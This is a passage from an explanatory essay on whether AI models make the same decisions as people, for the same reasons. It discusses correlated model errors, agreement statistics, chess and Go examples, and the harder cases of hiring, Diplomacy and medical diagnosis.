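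| Set of questions | Agreement with human labels, individual models | Agreement, majority vote | Questions on which all 32 models disagreed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 59.7–72.0% | 68.6% | 38 |
| SNLI | 71.2–85.3% | 86.5% | 8 |
| αNLI | 84.4–93.5% | 93.0% | 4 |

If the models' errors had been unrelated, all 32 would almost never have been wrong together, and a majority vote should have easily beaten any single model. The vote beat the best model on only one of the three sets. A researcher who replaced 32 people with these models would get far fewer than 32 independent opinions.

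*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern across 2,485 pairs of models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three equally tempting wrong answers, unrelated errors would match only a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so better models may not bring more variety.

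Shared errors can have causes other than the models' training. Some questions may be badly worded or wrongly labelled, and people would also disagree with those labels. To find out whether language models can replace a group of people, researchers need to give the same questions to many people and compare how often people and models give each answer, including each wrong one. The same reasoning supports judging chess models by the probabilities they give to all the moves people play.

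### Why matching actions does not show matching reasons

Two decision makers can err on the same questions merely because those questions are hard. Suppose half the pictures in a test are clear and half are blurred. Two observers use unrelated methods, and each errs on 5% of the clear pictures and 55% of the blurred ones. Overall, each is right 70% of the time, so chance alone would make them both right or both wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the pictures. The actual share is

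½(0.95² + 0.05²) + ½(0.45² + 0.55²) = 70.5%

This gives a κ of (0.705 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.30, almost as high as the 0.33 that Geirhos and colleagues found between people. The blur alone produces this consistency, because the observers' errors are unrelated within each kind of picture. A high κ therefore shows that two observers find similar pictures difficult, but not that they recognise objects in the same way.

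Even if an AI's moves match a human's perfectly, the two may have different reasons for making them. Suppose two chess players both retreat a bishop, one because a pawn is attacking it and the other to use it on the other side of the board. To tell these reasons apart, a researcher could remove the pawn and see which player still retreats. A record of ordinary games may contain no position that separates the two reasons, however many games it includes.

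The single-word changes in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* are a test of this kind. People and language models responded similarly to them, which is better evidence of a shared process than similar scores on a fixed set of questions. But they could have responded similarly for different reasons. A person might misread the question because of a habit of attention, while a model might have learned which words usually appear together. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to test further changes for which they predict different answers.

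The reasons for a behaviour matter most in situations that the records don't cover. KataGo chose good moves in millions of ordinary games, but the ring attack showed that it had not learned a reliable way to judge whether a group of stones is safe. Similarly, one assistant might refuse to delete files because it recognises that the user needs them, and another because its training examples happened to include few deletions. The two would behave alike until someone made an unfamiliar kind of request.

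### What is harder outside games

Chess players broadly agree on what counts as winning, but many decisions outside games have no agreed goal. In hiring, an employer may want the most productive applicant, while applicants want a fair process and the law may require something else. The tomato soup example shows that a cooperative game can raise the same problem when one player cares about something other than the score.

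Chess and Go also have engines that are usually much better than the players and can estimate what would have happened after a move that nobody made. But an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a bank never learns whether someone it refused a loan would have repaid it. Researchers can measure how often a program makes the same choices as past decision makers, but a program then scores higher for repeating their mistakes and prejudices.

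A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, so it is easy to tell whether two players made the same one. In Diplomacy, each unit has an average of 26 valid orders, so a player with five units has about 26⁵, or 12 million, combinations. Actions are even harder to compare in free conversation. Wongkamjan and colleagues had people annotate 8,878 pieces of text to train a program that extracts intended moves from messages, and their detector of broken commitments was still wrong about half the time when it flagged one. Researchers who study emails, lessons or business negotiations would have to define the actions before they could compare them.

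Finally, chess provides an enormous number of comparable decisions. Each of the original Maia models learned from 12 million games, while Carroll and colleagues had about 16 recordings per kitchen. In two of the kitchens, the model trained on those recordings predicted people very poorly. Outside games, records often omit facts about a person's situation, so two decisions that look comparable may have looked different to the people who made them.

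Some fields meet several of these conditions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues mention medicine, law, hiring and lending as fields where researchers have begun to ask how closely AI can match expert decisions. In medicine, a doctor who reads a scan often chooses from a short list of diagnoses, hospitals keep many records of these decisions, and a later biopsy can sometimes show whether the diagnosis was right. Researchers could therefore compare a program with doctors of different experience levels, one scan at a time, much as they do with players in chess.

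Acting like a doctor may be the wrong aim for a program that looks for tumours. Suppose a doctor and a program each miss 10 of 100 tumours. Together they will miss all 10 if they make the same errors, but only about one if their errors are unrelated. A hospital that wants a second reader should therefore prefer a program whose errors differ from the doctor's, while a medical school that wants to predict students' mistakes should prefer one that makes the same mistakes.

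Medical records also provide no way to check every decision, as chess does for every move. Doctors usually order a biopsy only when they suspect a problem. If a program flags a scan that the doctor considered normal, there may be no test result to show which was right. A better program could help most in these cases, and hospitals would need to follow up some of these patients to find out whether it does.
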